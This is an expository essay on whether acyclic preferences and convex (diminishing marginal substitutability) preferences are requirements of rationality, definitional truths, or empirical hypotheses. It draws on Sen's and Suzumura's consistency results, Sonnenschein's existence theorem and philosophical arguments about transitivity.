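# Acyclic preferences and diminishing marginal substitutability: requirements of rational choice or empirical hypotheses?

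## The two conditions and the ways a condition can be "required"

Rational choice theory describes an agent as ranking its options and choosing one that it ranks highest. Economists use it to predict what people buy, and philosophers and decision theorists use much the same theory to work out what people ought to do. Most of the theory's conditions concern how an agent's preferences relate to each other, not what the agent should want. In an example from Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Yolanda's preference for blueberries over strawberries is neither right nor wrong by itself, but if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

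This report concerns two such conditions. Preferences are acyclic if no chain of them leads back to the option it started from, as one would if Yolanda also preferred strawberries to cherries. They show diminishing marginal substitutability if, as an agent gets more of one good, it will give up less of another for an extra unit of the first. Both conditions sound sensible, and much of economic theory uses them. It is less clear whether an agent that violates one has made a mistake or just differs from the agents economists had in mind.

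### Rankings and cycles

An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. The phrase "at least as good as" covers both cases.

Completeness is the condition that the agent ranks any two options, either placing one above the other or ranking them equally. People often fail to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Such a gap in her ranking differs from indifference, because adding a small bonus to one option would lead an indifferent person to choose it but may leave her still unable to rank the two.

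Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Acyclicity is weaker and rules out only loops made entirely of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The encyclopedia describes how such a loop might arise for someone choosing among boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because of the red ball, box 2 to box 3 because of the green, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. In each comparison, the other two colours make no difference to her.

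Preferences can be acyclic without being transitive, even with only three options. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. Its preferences are acyclic because no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. They are not transitive because the agent considers C at least as good as A and A at least as good as B, which under transitivity would make C at least as good as B, yet it prefers B to C.

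A more familiar case involves a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain more sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference one grain makes is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Her indifference is not transitive, but as long as every strict preference she has is for less sugar, her preferences satisfy acyclicity. The encyclopedia calls any loop with at least one strict step "cyclic preferences", so in its wider sense both the coffee drinker and the agent who is indifferent between A and C have cyclic preferences, although both satisfy acyclicity. Acyclicity rules out only loops in which every step is strict, and this is enough to guarantee that any finite menu has at least one option that the agent ranks nothing above.

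If preferences are complete and transitive, numbers can usually represent them. Where options vary continuously, economists add a condition that ranks do not jump. Hausman pictures an agent, Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is a utility function for Jill. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 serves as well as 1, 50, 5000. Jill cannot list options this way if her preferences form a cycle or follow the earlier A, B, C pattern, which would require A to be both on a higher row than C and on the same row.

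### Bundles and rates of exchange

Diminishing marginal substitutability can be defined only for options that come in amounts. Economists write (x, y) for a bundle of x units of one good and y units of another, and draw an indifference curve through all the bundles that an agent ranks equally. The steepness of the curve at a point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is the most y the agent would give up for one more unit of x. CORE Econ's textbook unit *The rules of the game* notes that the slope is negative and that the rate is its absolute value. Substitutability diminishes when this rate falls as the agent moves along the curve, gaining x and losing y while staying equally well off.

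The general form of the condition is convexity. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call preferences convex when, if bundle a is at least as good as bundle b, every mixture of a and b is also at least as good as b. For instance, if (2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 2), then their half-and-half mixture, (1, 1), is also at least as good as (0, 2).

Their proof that convexity rules out a rising rate can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that more of either good is always better, and that an agent is indifferent between (10, 10), (11, 9) and (12, 7). The agent would give up one unit of y for an eleventh unit of x and two for a twelfth, so the rate is rising. An equal mixture of (10, 10) and (12, 7) is (11, 8.5). If the agent's preferences were convex, this mixture would be at least as good as (12, 7), and therefore at least as good as (11, 9). But it has the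 same amount of x as (11, 9) and less y, so it must be worse, and the preferences cannot be convex.

The proof allows the rate to be constant. Someone who will always swap one unit for one unit has straight indifference curves and convex preferences. A falling rate requires strict convexity, which means that a mixture of two different bundles is better than the worse of them. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, uses "weakly convex" for what Osborne and Rubinstein call convex, and "convex" for preferences where a mixture of two bundles is better than the worse one whenever one is strictly better than the other. His results imply that these two kinds of convexity are equivalent if preferences are continuous and more of everything is better.

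### Concave functions, convex preferences

In this debate, "convex" describes preferences and "concave" describes a utility function, so both words can apply to the same agent. A function is concave if its value at a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values at the two ends, so its graph never lies below a straight line between two of its points. Osborne and Rubinstein show that preferences with a concave utility function are always convex. A weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so a mixture's utility must be at least that of the worse bundle.

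The reverse does not hold, because convex preferences can be represented by a utility function that is not concave. An agent that cares only about whichever good it has less of has convex preferences, represented by the concave function min{x, y}. Squaring this function leaves the rankings, and so the convexity of the preferences, unchanged, but the squared function is not concave. It assigns 0 to (0, 0) and 4 to (2, 2), but only 1 to their midpoint (1, 1), which is below the average of 2.

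Every utility function for convex preferences satisfies a weaker condition, quasi-concavity, which requires the value at a mixture to be at least the smaller of the two end values. The squared function satisfies this condition, since 1 is more than 0. Quasi-concavity depends only on the order of the rows on Jill's page, whereas concavity also depends on the numbers she wrote beside them. Some convex preferences have no concave utility function, however they are numbered. Debreu, in *Least concave utility functions* (online edition 2013), credits the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with raising and answering, in 1949, the question of whether one always exists.

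### Why diminishing marginal utility is a different condition

Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of a good adds less utility while the amounts of other goods stay fixed. This does not by itself imply that substitutability diminishes. The marginal rate of substitution equals the marginal utility of x divided by the marginal utility of y, so it must fall if the marginal utility of x falls as x increases and the marginal utility of y rises as y decreases. But diminishing marginal utility guarantees each of those changes only when the amount of the other good is fixed, and in substitution both amounts change.

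The flaw is that the marginal utility of one good can depend on how much the agent has of the other. McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution*, a note for students, works out the exact condition. Write Uₓ and Uᵧ for the marginal utilities, both positive, Uₓₓ and Uᵧᵧ for how fast each changes with its own good, and Uₓᵧ for how the marginal utility of one good changes with the amount of the other. The rate of substitution diminishes where

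2UₓᵧUₓUᵧ − Uᵧ²Uₓₓ − Uₓ²Uᵧᵧ > 0.

Diminishing marginal utility makes Uₓₓ and Uᵧᵧ negative, so the last two terms help satisfy the condition. But if Uₓᵧ is negative enough, the first term outweighs them and the condition fails.

For small amounts of both goods, the utility function u = 10(x + y) − (x² + y²)/2 − 2xy has this feature. With no y, the first unit of x adds 9.5, the second 8.5 and the third 7.5, and the same figures hold for y with no x, so marginal utility diminishes for each good. But because of the term −2xy, having more of one good also lowers the marginal utility of the other. An agent with one unit of x gains 8.5 from a second unit of x and only 7.5 from a first unit of y. So (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a utility of 18, while their mixture (1, 1) has a utility of 17, and convexity fails. Convexity also requires that the rate at which the agent would give up y for x not rise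 as it moves along an indifference curve towards more x. Here the rate is 0.75 units of y per unit of x at (0, 2) and about 1.33 at (2, 0), on the same curve. A well-known argument that a consumer without convex preferences would buy only one good starts from this preference for extremes over mixtures.

The opposite case is u = xy. Here the marginal utility of x is y, however much x the agent has. Yet along the curve where xy = 12, through (1, 12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 3), the agent gives up six units of y for its second unit of x, then two, then one, so substitutability diminishes even though marginal utility is constant. Beattie and LaFrance (2006), in *The Law of Demand versus Diminishing Marginal Utility*, use x²y², where every additional unit of a good adds more utility than the one before. Since x²y² is the square of xy, the indifference curves are the same. They quote Silberberg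 and Suen, who call the two ideas "entirely independent concepts" in their textbook. That seems right as long as utility represents only an order. The choice of numbers then affects whether marginal utility rises or falls, but not the rate at which an agent will trade one good for another.

The curvature of a utility function is meaningful when the options include gambles. In expected utility theory, an agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes, so concave utility over money amounts to risk aversion. If a person's utility is the square root of the sum she receives, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same to her as $25 for certain. Expected utility theory is equally compatible with risk aversion, indifference to risk and a liking for it. The forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses "concave" and "convex" in a similar way, to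 describe an agent's utility as a function of the quantity of resources it controls. An agent that is "concave" in that sense may or may not have convex preferences over bundles of different goods.

### Five things "required" can mean

The claim that preferences must be acyclic, or must be convex, can mean several things. Cowen (2001), in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?*, found that working economists read the rationality postulate in five ways: as a description of behaviour, as transitivity and nothing more, as a tautology, as a useful organizing category, and as an ideal to aim at. The second reading concerns which conditions rationality includes, rather than the sense in which they are required. The other four can each apply to a single condition. Philosophers have a further reading, on which a condition is part of what it takes to have preferences at all.

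A condition might be true by definition, in which case denying it would be a contradiction. A coherent description of someone who breaks the condition would show that it is not true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four properties that writers usually treat as part of the meaning of preference and indifference. One is that nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A. No experiment could test this. Acyclicity is not among the four, and the description of the buyer of ornaments seems coherent. But Hausman follows the philosopher John Broome in arguing that if preferring an option implies judging it better, transitivity follows from the logic of comparative words like "better than". Convexity is much less likely to be true by definition, because it applies only where options can be mixed, and people also have preferences among options that can't be, such as job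 candidates and holiday dates.

An easy way to make a condition true by definition is to redescribe every violation. Hausman imagines that Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different options, the cycle disappears. Cowen notes that economists can similarly attribute an apparent intransitivity to a change of preference over time. With enough freedom to reinterpret choices, nothing anyone did could count as a violation, and the condition would no longer be informative about how people choose. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This restores some content but requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about.

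A constitutive requirement is looser than a definition. An agent must largely meet it to count as having preferences at all, but can lapse now and then. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length was measuring. If talk of an agent's preferences stopped making sense as violations accumulated, that would be evidence that the requirement is constitutive. It would be evidence against this if we could still explain and predict an agent's conduct from its preferences when many of them were cyclic. But interpreters can always read an apparent violation charitably. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a man named Cyril picks F over G, then G over H, then H over F, and the charitable conclusion is that he has changed his mind. Sometimes that will be true, but if the only reason to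 think so is that the requirement would otherwise fail, his case doesn't support the requirement.

Treating a condition as a norm of rationality means accepting that agents can break it and holding that they are at fault when they do. Hausman reports that the graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green presents completeness and transitivity as axioms of rationality. Violations alone do not refute a norm. Hausman expects that experimenters could find intransitivities in anybody, given a long enough series of choices, but he compares them to slips in arithmetic, which do not show that the rules of arithmetic are wrong. A norm needs a reason behind it, for example that people who break it do worse by their own standards, or that their preferences no longer tell them what to choose. A case where someone has good reason to break the norm is evidence against it. Hausman finds nothing irrational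 in being unable to rank some alternatives, which counts against completeness as a norm, and Veit, in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, writes that researchers in the cognitive sciences and biology have found rational violations of transitivity. As for convexity, it is hard to see what the agent that ranks (1, 1) below (2, 0) has done wrong.

Data matter most when a condition is an empirical hypothesis about what agents in fact prefer, which is how Hausman reads the axioms in Hal Varian's textbook. Before testing such a hypothesis, the investigator has to decide what counts as the same option, because otherwise any apparent violation could be explained away by redescribing the options. The investigator also has to separate preferences from noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, observe that the many recorded violations of transitivity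 pose little problem for economic models if they come from somewhat erratic decisions, but a serious one if they reflect what people really prefer. Regenwetter and colleagues (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for any claim of violation, and thought the evidence at that time did not meet this standard. An empirical hypothesis can also be roughly true, so a few exceptions would not refute it, though a large and systematic pattern of them would.

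Finally, a condition can be a modelling convention, which theorists adopt because it makes their work easier. The lecture slides *Classical Demand Theory* list completeness and transitivity under "rational", and convexity and continuity under "tractability". The McGraw Hill note shows that diminishing marginal utility does not imply a diminishing rate of substitution. It concludes that economists must simply assume the latter, and calls the assumption reasonable. Convenience and good results are reasons to adopt a convention, and the fact that it is false is not a decisive objection. Cowen describes economists who regard expected utility theory as falsifiable and indeed false, but still use it because nothing else is as tractable. A convention is bad if the conclusions of interest depend on it and are wrong, or if they would follow just as well without it.

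The same condition can have more than one of these statuses. Transitivity can be a norm and, if we also assume that people are roughly rational, a hypothesis about how they choose. But each status needs its own support. Convex preferences can simplify a proof, but that is not evidence that a consumer without them is irrational. And if many experimental subjects had cyclic preferences, that would not show that cycles are reasonable.

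## What each condition does for the existence of a best option

The simplest argument that rationality requires acyclic preferences assumes that choosing rationally means picking a best option, which is possible only if there is one. The economist Amartya Sen proved that an agent with complete preferences has a best option on every finite menu (the set of options open to the agent on some occasion) if and only if those preferences are acyclic. But a consumer's menu is usually infinite, and there convexity can ensure that some option is unbeaten even if the agent's preferences are cyclic.

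### Finite menus

An option is best if the agent considers it at least as good as everything else on the menu. If the agent's preferences are complete, acyclicity guarantees that every finite menu has a best option. Suppose the agent starts with any option on the menu and keeps moving to one it strictly prefers. It can never return to an earlier option, because the options along the way would then form a cycle of strict preferences. Since the menu is finite, the agent must eventually stop at an option to which it prefers nothing else on the menu. Because its preferences are complete, it considers that option at least as good as all the others.

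Acyclicity is also necessary. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then a menu of just those three has no best option, because for each one there is another that the agent prefers. Likewise, a menu made up of the members of a longer cycle has no best option.

Without completeness, the first half of the proof shows only that some option is unbeaten, meaning that the agent prefers nothing on the menu to it. Suzumura (2006), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, distinguishes an unbeaten option from a best one. Someone who cannot rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the giant panda has two unbeaten options and no best one. Suzumura also points out that an observer can always reinterpret choosing unbeaten options as choosing best ones by treating each unranked pair as a tie, though these ties may not be transitive.

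Sen's theorem gives no reason to require full transitivity, because an agent can always have a best option without it. For example, an agent may prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. These preferences are not transitive, but A is a best option on every menu that includes it, and B is best when only B and C are available.

The coffee drinker who cannot taste a grain of sugar is in the same position. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives a version with 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, up to five cubes. Suppose that the drinker likes less sugar but can taste only differences of half a cube or more. If we number the cups from 0 to 400, she prefers cup 0 to cup 50 and everything sweeter, and is indifferent between cup 0 and cups 1 to 49. Offered all 401, she has fifty best options,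 cups 0 to 49. On any smaller menu, the least sweet cup is always among the best.

Transitivity would add a kind of regularity between menus. If the drinker's preferences were complete and transitive, any cup she ranked equally with a best cup would also be best. Without transitivity, she will take either cup when offered only 49 and 60, but when all the cups are available, cup 49 is among the best and cup 60 is not. Whether she should want the regularity depends on what she cares about. She can infer that cup 60 is sweeter than cup 49, because she can tell cup 60 from cup 0 but not cup 49 from cup 0. That is a reason to prefer cup 49 if she is avoiding sugar for her health, but it is hard to see why she should prefer it if she cares only about taste.

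### Filling the gaps in a ranking

Some agents have acyclic preferences that they could not extend to a full ranking without changing their minds. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, between C and D, and between D and A, and cannot rank the remaining pairs. There is only one strict preference, so there is no cycle of strict preferences. But the three ties would require a full ranking to put all four options level, which contradicts the preference for A over B.

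In 1976 Suzumura introduced a condition that rules this out, now often called Suzumura consistency. It forbids any loop of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, place it between acyclicity and transitivity in strength. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view on how A compares with C, satisfies Suzumura consistency but not transitivity, which requires A to be at least as good as C.

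If preferences are complete, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C. By completeness, the agent strictly prefers C to A, which creates a cycle containing a strict preference. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. The coffee drinker's preferences are complete but not transitive, so they violate Suzumura consistency, even though her strict preferences are transitive.

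Suzumura proved that his condition is the weakest one that guarantees a full ranking which keeps all the agent's existing comparisons. No full ranking can keep a loop with a strict step, because it would have to put some option both above another and no higher than it. If there is no such loop, the agent can add every comparison that its chains imply, such as ranking A at least as high as C when A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. These additions never overturn a strict preference, since only a loop with a strict step could do that. The enlarged set of comparisons is transitive, and Szpilrajn had shown in 1930 how to extend transitive comparisons to a full ranking.

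This gives a reason to ask for more than acyclicity, but the reason now depends on the idea that an agent's comparisons should fit into some possible complete ranking, and no longer on the agent's need for a best option. Someone could reasonably reject that idea. The coffee drinker's comparisons don't fit into any complete ranking, yet she always has a best cup. Bossert and Suzumura also defend the condition as exactly what is needed to avoid a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss.

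### Infinite menus and convexity

If goods are divisible, a consumer can afford infinitely many bundles, and acyclicity no longer guarantees that one of them is best. Suppose someone who always prefers more money can have any sum below $100, but not $100 itself. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but whatever sum she picks, a slightly larger one is available.

To exclude such cases, economists assume that menus are compact, which for bundles of goods means that they are bounded and include their edges. They also assume some form of continuity, for example that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers A to anything close enough to B. *A Note on Maximal Elements for Acyclic Binary Relations* (Zuanon, 2009) proves that acyclicity and a weak continuity condition guarantee an unbeaten option on a compact menu.

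A consumer's demand is the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* describes the worry that without transitivity there may be no such bundle, and that the theory of market equilibrium would then collapse. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that convexity can ensure a best bundle exists even when preferences are not acyclic.

His theorem concerns menus that are compact and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two available options is also available. One example is the set of bundles a consumer can afford at fixed prices. Border's *Fixed point theory* gives a version with two conditions on preferences. The first is that no option is a mixture of options that the agent prefers to it. The second is a form of continuity: if the agent prefers something to an option, then there is a single alternative that the agent prefers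 to that option and to everything sufficiently close to it. Under these conditions, some option on the menu is unbeaten, even though neither condition on preferences rules out cycles.

The first condition holds if, for every option, the set of options the agent prefers to it is convex and does not include that option. When preferences are complete and transitive, these sets are all convex exactly when preferences are convex in the earlier sense, that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two.

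Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983), in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*, generalize the theorem and give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that for every option on the menu, there is another that the agent prefers. Continuity then lets us assign to each option a mixture of options that the agent prefers to it, so that a small change in the option changes the mixture only slightly. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point fixed. That point would be a mixture of options that the agent prefers to it, which the first condition forbids.

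### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose, for example, that an agent has to choose a way of playing rock-paper-scissors, and prefers one way to another if it would beat the other more often than it would lose to it. The pure options are to play always rock, always paper or always scissors. The agent prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, so its preferences are cyclic. If these three are the only options, none is best, as Sen's theorem implies.

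Now let the agent mix. Write (r, p, s) for playing rock, paper and scissors with those probabilities. Against another mixture (r′, p′, s′), the chance of winning minus the chance of losing is

(pr′ + sp′ + rs′) − (rp′ + ps′ + sr′).

The agent prefers the first mixture if this margin is positive. If two mixtures each have a positive margin against a third, so does any mixture of the two, because its margin is a weighted average of theirs. The set of mixtures preferred to any given one is therefore convex. The margin of any mixture against itself is zero, so the agent prefers no mixture to itself. The margin changes continuously with the probabilities, so a positive margin stays positive after a small enough change in either mixture. All the conditions of Sonnenschein's theorem hold.

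The unbeaten option is the equal mixture, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any way of playing wins against it a third of the time and loses a third of the time, so the margin is zero. No other mixture is unbeaten. For example, half rock and half paper loses to always playing paper, which wins half the time and draws the rest. The agent still prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, but now it has an option that is at least as good as every other option.

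The theorem applies to smaller convex menus too. If the agent must play rock at least half the time, the equal mixture is unavailable, and the best option is half rock and half paper.

Allowing the agent to mix changes its menu but not its preferences. Whether mixing gives an agent with cyclic preferences a best option depends on how it ranks lotteries. In the game, playing unpredictably has value because the agent cares about its chance of winning. The buyer of Christmas ornaments, who has cyclic preferences among three boxes, could also let a die decide, but whichever box she got, she would prefer another.

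### Demand without transitivity

Economists have used results like Sonnenschein's to build a theory of consumers whose preferences are not transitive. Gerasimou (2010), in *Consumer theory with bounded rational preferences*, proves that demand exists for a class of convex preferences that need not be complete or transitive. Unlike an ordinary utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle, his representation assigns one to each pair of bundles, much as the margin in the game does for each pair of mixtures.

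*Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory* (Quah 2000) studies non-transitive preferences for which demand varies continuously with prices and income. A consumer with such preferences satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if she buys x when she could have afforded y, she never buys y when she could afford x. She may violate the strong axiom, which extends this rule to longer chains of purchases. With only two goods, the weak axiom ensures that her revealed preferences are transitive. Bossert and Suzumura credit this result to Rose (1958), and credit Gale (1960) with showing that it fails with more than two goods.

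The theory is useful even if every individual's preferences are transitive. When many consumers with different preferences and incomes shop in the same market, their total purchases need not match those of a single consumer maximizing utility. Quah argues that the theoretical case for market demand satisfying the weak axiom is much better than the case for it satisfying the strong one. He also shows that, under mild conditions, any demand function satisfying the weak axiom could come from one of the non-transitive preferences in his class.

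So if preferences are continuous, either acyclicity or convexity is enough to guarantee an unbeaten bundle on a consumer's budget. The agent in the game has convex but cyclic preferences. The consumer discussed earlier, who ranks (1, 1) below both (2, 0) and (0, 2), has acyclic preferences that aren't convex, and because they come from a continuous utility function, she has a best bundle on every compact menu. If guaranteeing a best option were enough to make a condition a requirement of rationality, there would be a case for counting convexity as one on these menus. That seems too strong a conclusion about convexity, which suggests that the argument also proves less about acyclicity than it first appears to.

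### Which menus count

A defender of acyclicity can answer that many real menus are finite and do not allow mixtures. An employer choosing among three job candidates, for example, cannot hire a third of each. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument for acyclicity depend on which menus an agent might face. Sen's theorem gives acyclicity only if every finite menu must have a best option. A cycle among A, B and C causes no difficulty if those three never appear together without a fourth option that the agent prefers to all of them.

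Suzumura agrees with Sen that there is no convincing reason to study only the menus that budgets create, but adds that there is no specific reason to include all finite menus either. The best reason to include them may be that preferences are supposed to guide an agent in situations it has not met yet. An agent with a preference cycle would get no guidance on a menu of the cycle's members. It would have this defect even if, by luck, it never faced that menu.

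### Whether rational choice means picking a best option

That still assumes that an agent needs a best option for guidance. Bossert and Suzumura start from a looser idea, taken from the economist Lionel Robbins, that rational behaviour is at least purposive. They then interpret purposive choice as choosing best or unbeaten options according to some preference. In a passage they quote, Robbins denied that purposive action has to be completely consistent.

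An agent can choose with a purpose without choosing a best option. Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice", settling for something good enough, and Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, models this as choice by someone who does not fully perceive her own preferences among the options. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) examine a rule that requires only that the choice be no worse than a reference point, such as the status quo. An agent whose preferences run in a circle can always follow this rule by keeping what it has. The rule may be a poor one for someone with a clearly better option available. But when the agent prefers some other option on the menu to each one it could choose, it is pointless to criticize the agent for not choosing the best option, because there isn't one.

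*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) raises a different problem, in which the available options affect what it is reasonable to choose. A dinner guest is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken this one. Both choices are sensible, but a fixed preference over "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple", with or without cycles, could make both best only if she were indifferent between nothing and this apple, and she isn't, because she would like the apple.

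In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating what the person chooses from what she cares about. She prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people use cocaine. She learns from the longer menu which kind of house it is. Her preferences over outcomes can be transitive and the same for both menus, so she can still be choosing a best option, as long as the options are described by their outcomes and by what she knows about them.

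The apple example is harder to explain, because the second apple tells the guest nothing new. Bossert and Suzumura treat politeness as a rule that forbids certain options on certain menus, and require only that her choice be at least as good as every permitted option. The rule forbids taking the only apple, so she takes nothing, but it lets her take one when there are two. A preference for an apple over nothing then explains both choices.

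This works for the guest because most people recognize the rule about the last apple. But Bossert and Suzumura allow the rules to forbid any options, as long as something remains permitted on each menu, so we could explain any behaviour by supposing that a rule forbids whatever the agent did not choose. Counting "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple" has the same problem. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same across menus, and rely on intuition instead. Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused", because we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the agent's aims, values or norms.

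His cases also bear on his own theorem. The proof that a cycle leaves some menu without a best option applies the preferences between A and B, B and C, and C and A to a menu of all three. This is valid only if adding the third option does not change how the agent ranks the other two. The buyer of ornaments might attend to one colour whenever she compares two boxes, but to all the colours when she sees three boxes side by side, and then find one of the boxes best. Her choices from pairs would still form a cycle, but whether her preferences do too depends on whether she has a good reason to treat a box differently when a third is available.

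## Whether consistency belongs to the meaning of "preference" and "better"

The philosophers Donald Davidson and John Broome have defended transitivity without appealing to menus or best options. Davidson argued that we could not credit an agent with preferences at all unless they were largely transitive. Broome argues that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, whatever we are comparing. Either argument would also count against cycles, because if an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, transitivity implies that it prefers A to itself, which makes no sense.

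### Preference and length

Davidson starts his argument by comparing preference with length. If a surveyor reported that rod A is longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we would suspect a faulty ruler, or a rod that had expanded in the sun, before we accepted that "longer than" can be cyclic. In a passage that Veit quotes, Davidson writes that we must "strive to interpret 'longer than' so that it comes out transitive", and he takes the same view of "preferred to".

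The comparison matters because we don't observe preferences directly but infer them from what people do and say, together with what we think they believe. A diner who picks fish over chicken may prefer fish, or may think the chicken has spoiled. To tell which, we have to assume that her preferences are consistent, which for Davidson includes being transitive.

Davidson held that an agent can violate transitivity occasionally but not most of the time, because he thought irrationality was possible only against a background of largely rational thought and action. He also knew something of how people choose in practice, since he and Suppes conducted several experiments on decision making, as Suppes recalls in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*. Transitivity is not a logical law about preferences on Davidson's view, because the view allows one cycle among hundreds of orderly preferences.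 A logical law would have no exceptions, just as no bachelor is ever married. Davidson's argument shows at most that an agent with preferences will mostly avoid cycles, which leaves open whether any particular cycle is a mistake.

Even that weaker claim is doubtful. For the rock-paper-scissors player from the previous section, every preference among the three pure options belongs to a cycle. Yet we know what it prefers and can predict what it would choose from any pair. We can give a number to each pair of options, although we can't give one to each option as we can with lengths. The economist Paul Anand, whose argument Veit reports, compares preferences to sports results. A low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the champions, and "beats" is a clear relation even though it can form a cycle. Anand does not claim that preferences really are like this, only that we need not model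 them on length.

A defender of Davidson could answer that we understand the player only because it has an orderly aim of winning more often than it loses. That seems right. But then interpretation requires that an agent's preferences make sense given its aims, and cyclic preferences sometimes do.

### "Better than" as a comparative

Broome argues from the meaning of "better". Words like "taller" and "heavier" compare how much of some property two things have. A woman who is taller than her brother must also be taller than anyone shorter than him, and we know this without measuring them. If "better" similarly means having more goodness, then whatever goodness consists in, A cannot be better than B while B is better than C and C is better than A.

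Not every relation works this way. London is west of Delhi, New York is west of London, Tokyo is west of New York, and Delhi is west of Tokyo, if we take the shorter way round each time. These claims don't contradict each other, because being west of somewhere depends on how two places are related, and no place has an amount of "westness" by itself. So Broome's argument works only if "better than" resembles "taller than" rather than "west of". The grammar suggests it does, but someone who thinks different considerations matter in different comparisons will say the grammar is misleading. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, doubts that the transitivity of goodness is as secure as the law of non-contradiction. He also asks why a truth of logic should have authority over what people choose, when logic usually governs what they believe.

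If Broome is right about betterness, extending his conclusion to preferences still requires two assumptions. The first is that preferring an option involves judging it better. This is at least debatable, since a smoker may want a cigarette while thinking it would be better not to have one. The second is that the agent's judgements are consistent. People can hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and someone might judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A without noticing the problem. She would be mistaken, but she would still hold those judgements. So cycles of preference are not impossible by definition, even if cycles of betterness are. The rule against them would be a norm, like the rule against contradictory beliefs.

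The economist Robert Sugden (1991) explains in *Rational Choice* why followers of David Hume would reject the first of these steps. Hume held that desires are feelings, which cannot be true or false and therefore cannot contradict each other. Sugden points out that a Humean could call intransitive preferences irrational only by showing that they rest on inconsistent beliefs. Nineteenth-century economists could avoid this problem. William Stanley Jevons assumed that all pleasures and pains reduce to a single quantity, utility, and that people desire as much of it as possible. Their preferences are then transitive for the same reason that "taller than" is. But this makes transitivity depend on a psychological theory, which Jevons regarded as a simplification good enough for economics.

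Neither the meaning of "better" nor the analogy with length supports convexity. Someone may think that either two weeks by the sea or two weeks in the mountains would be better than a week in each. She has not misused the word "better", and we can easily understand what she prefers.

### Long pains and small steps

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" is not transitive. One of their arguments compares pains. Two years of torture seems better than a slightly less intense pain that lasts several times as long. That pain seems better than one that is slightly milder still and lasts several times longer. Continuing this way, we eventually reach something like a mosquito bite that itches for a very long time. Each pain in the series seems better than the next, so by transitivity the torture should be better than the itch. But most people think the itch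 is better, however long it lasts.

Temkin's explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are about equally intense, duration determines which is worse, but when one is torture and the other an itch, intensity does. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) also describes choice as essentially comparative and concludes that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

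Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve replied that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never catch a tortoise because he must first cover infinitely many ever smaller distances. A simple measure of badness illustrates their point. Let a pain of intensity i lasting t years have badness

i × t/(1 + t).

Making a pain more intense or longer always makes it worse, but its badness never quite reaches its intensity. So for every pain there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough, as Rachels and Temkin suppose. But a year at intensity 10 has a badness of 5, and a pain of intensity 1 never has a badness above 1. The series gets worse at every step only if the reductions in intensity keep shrinking, and it never reaches the itch.

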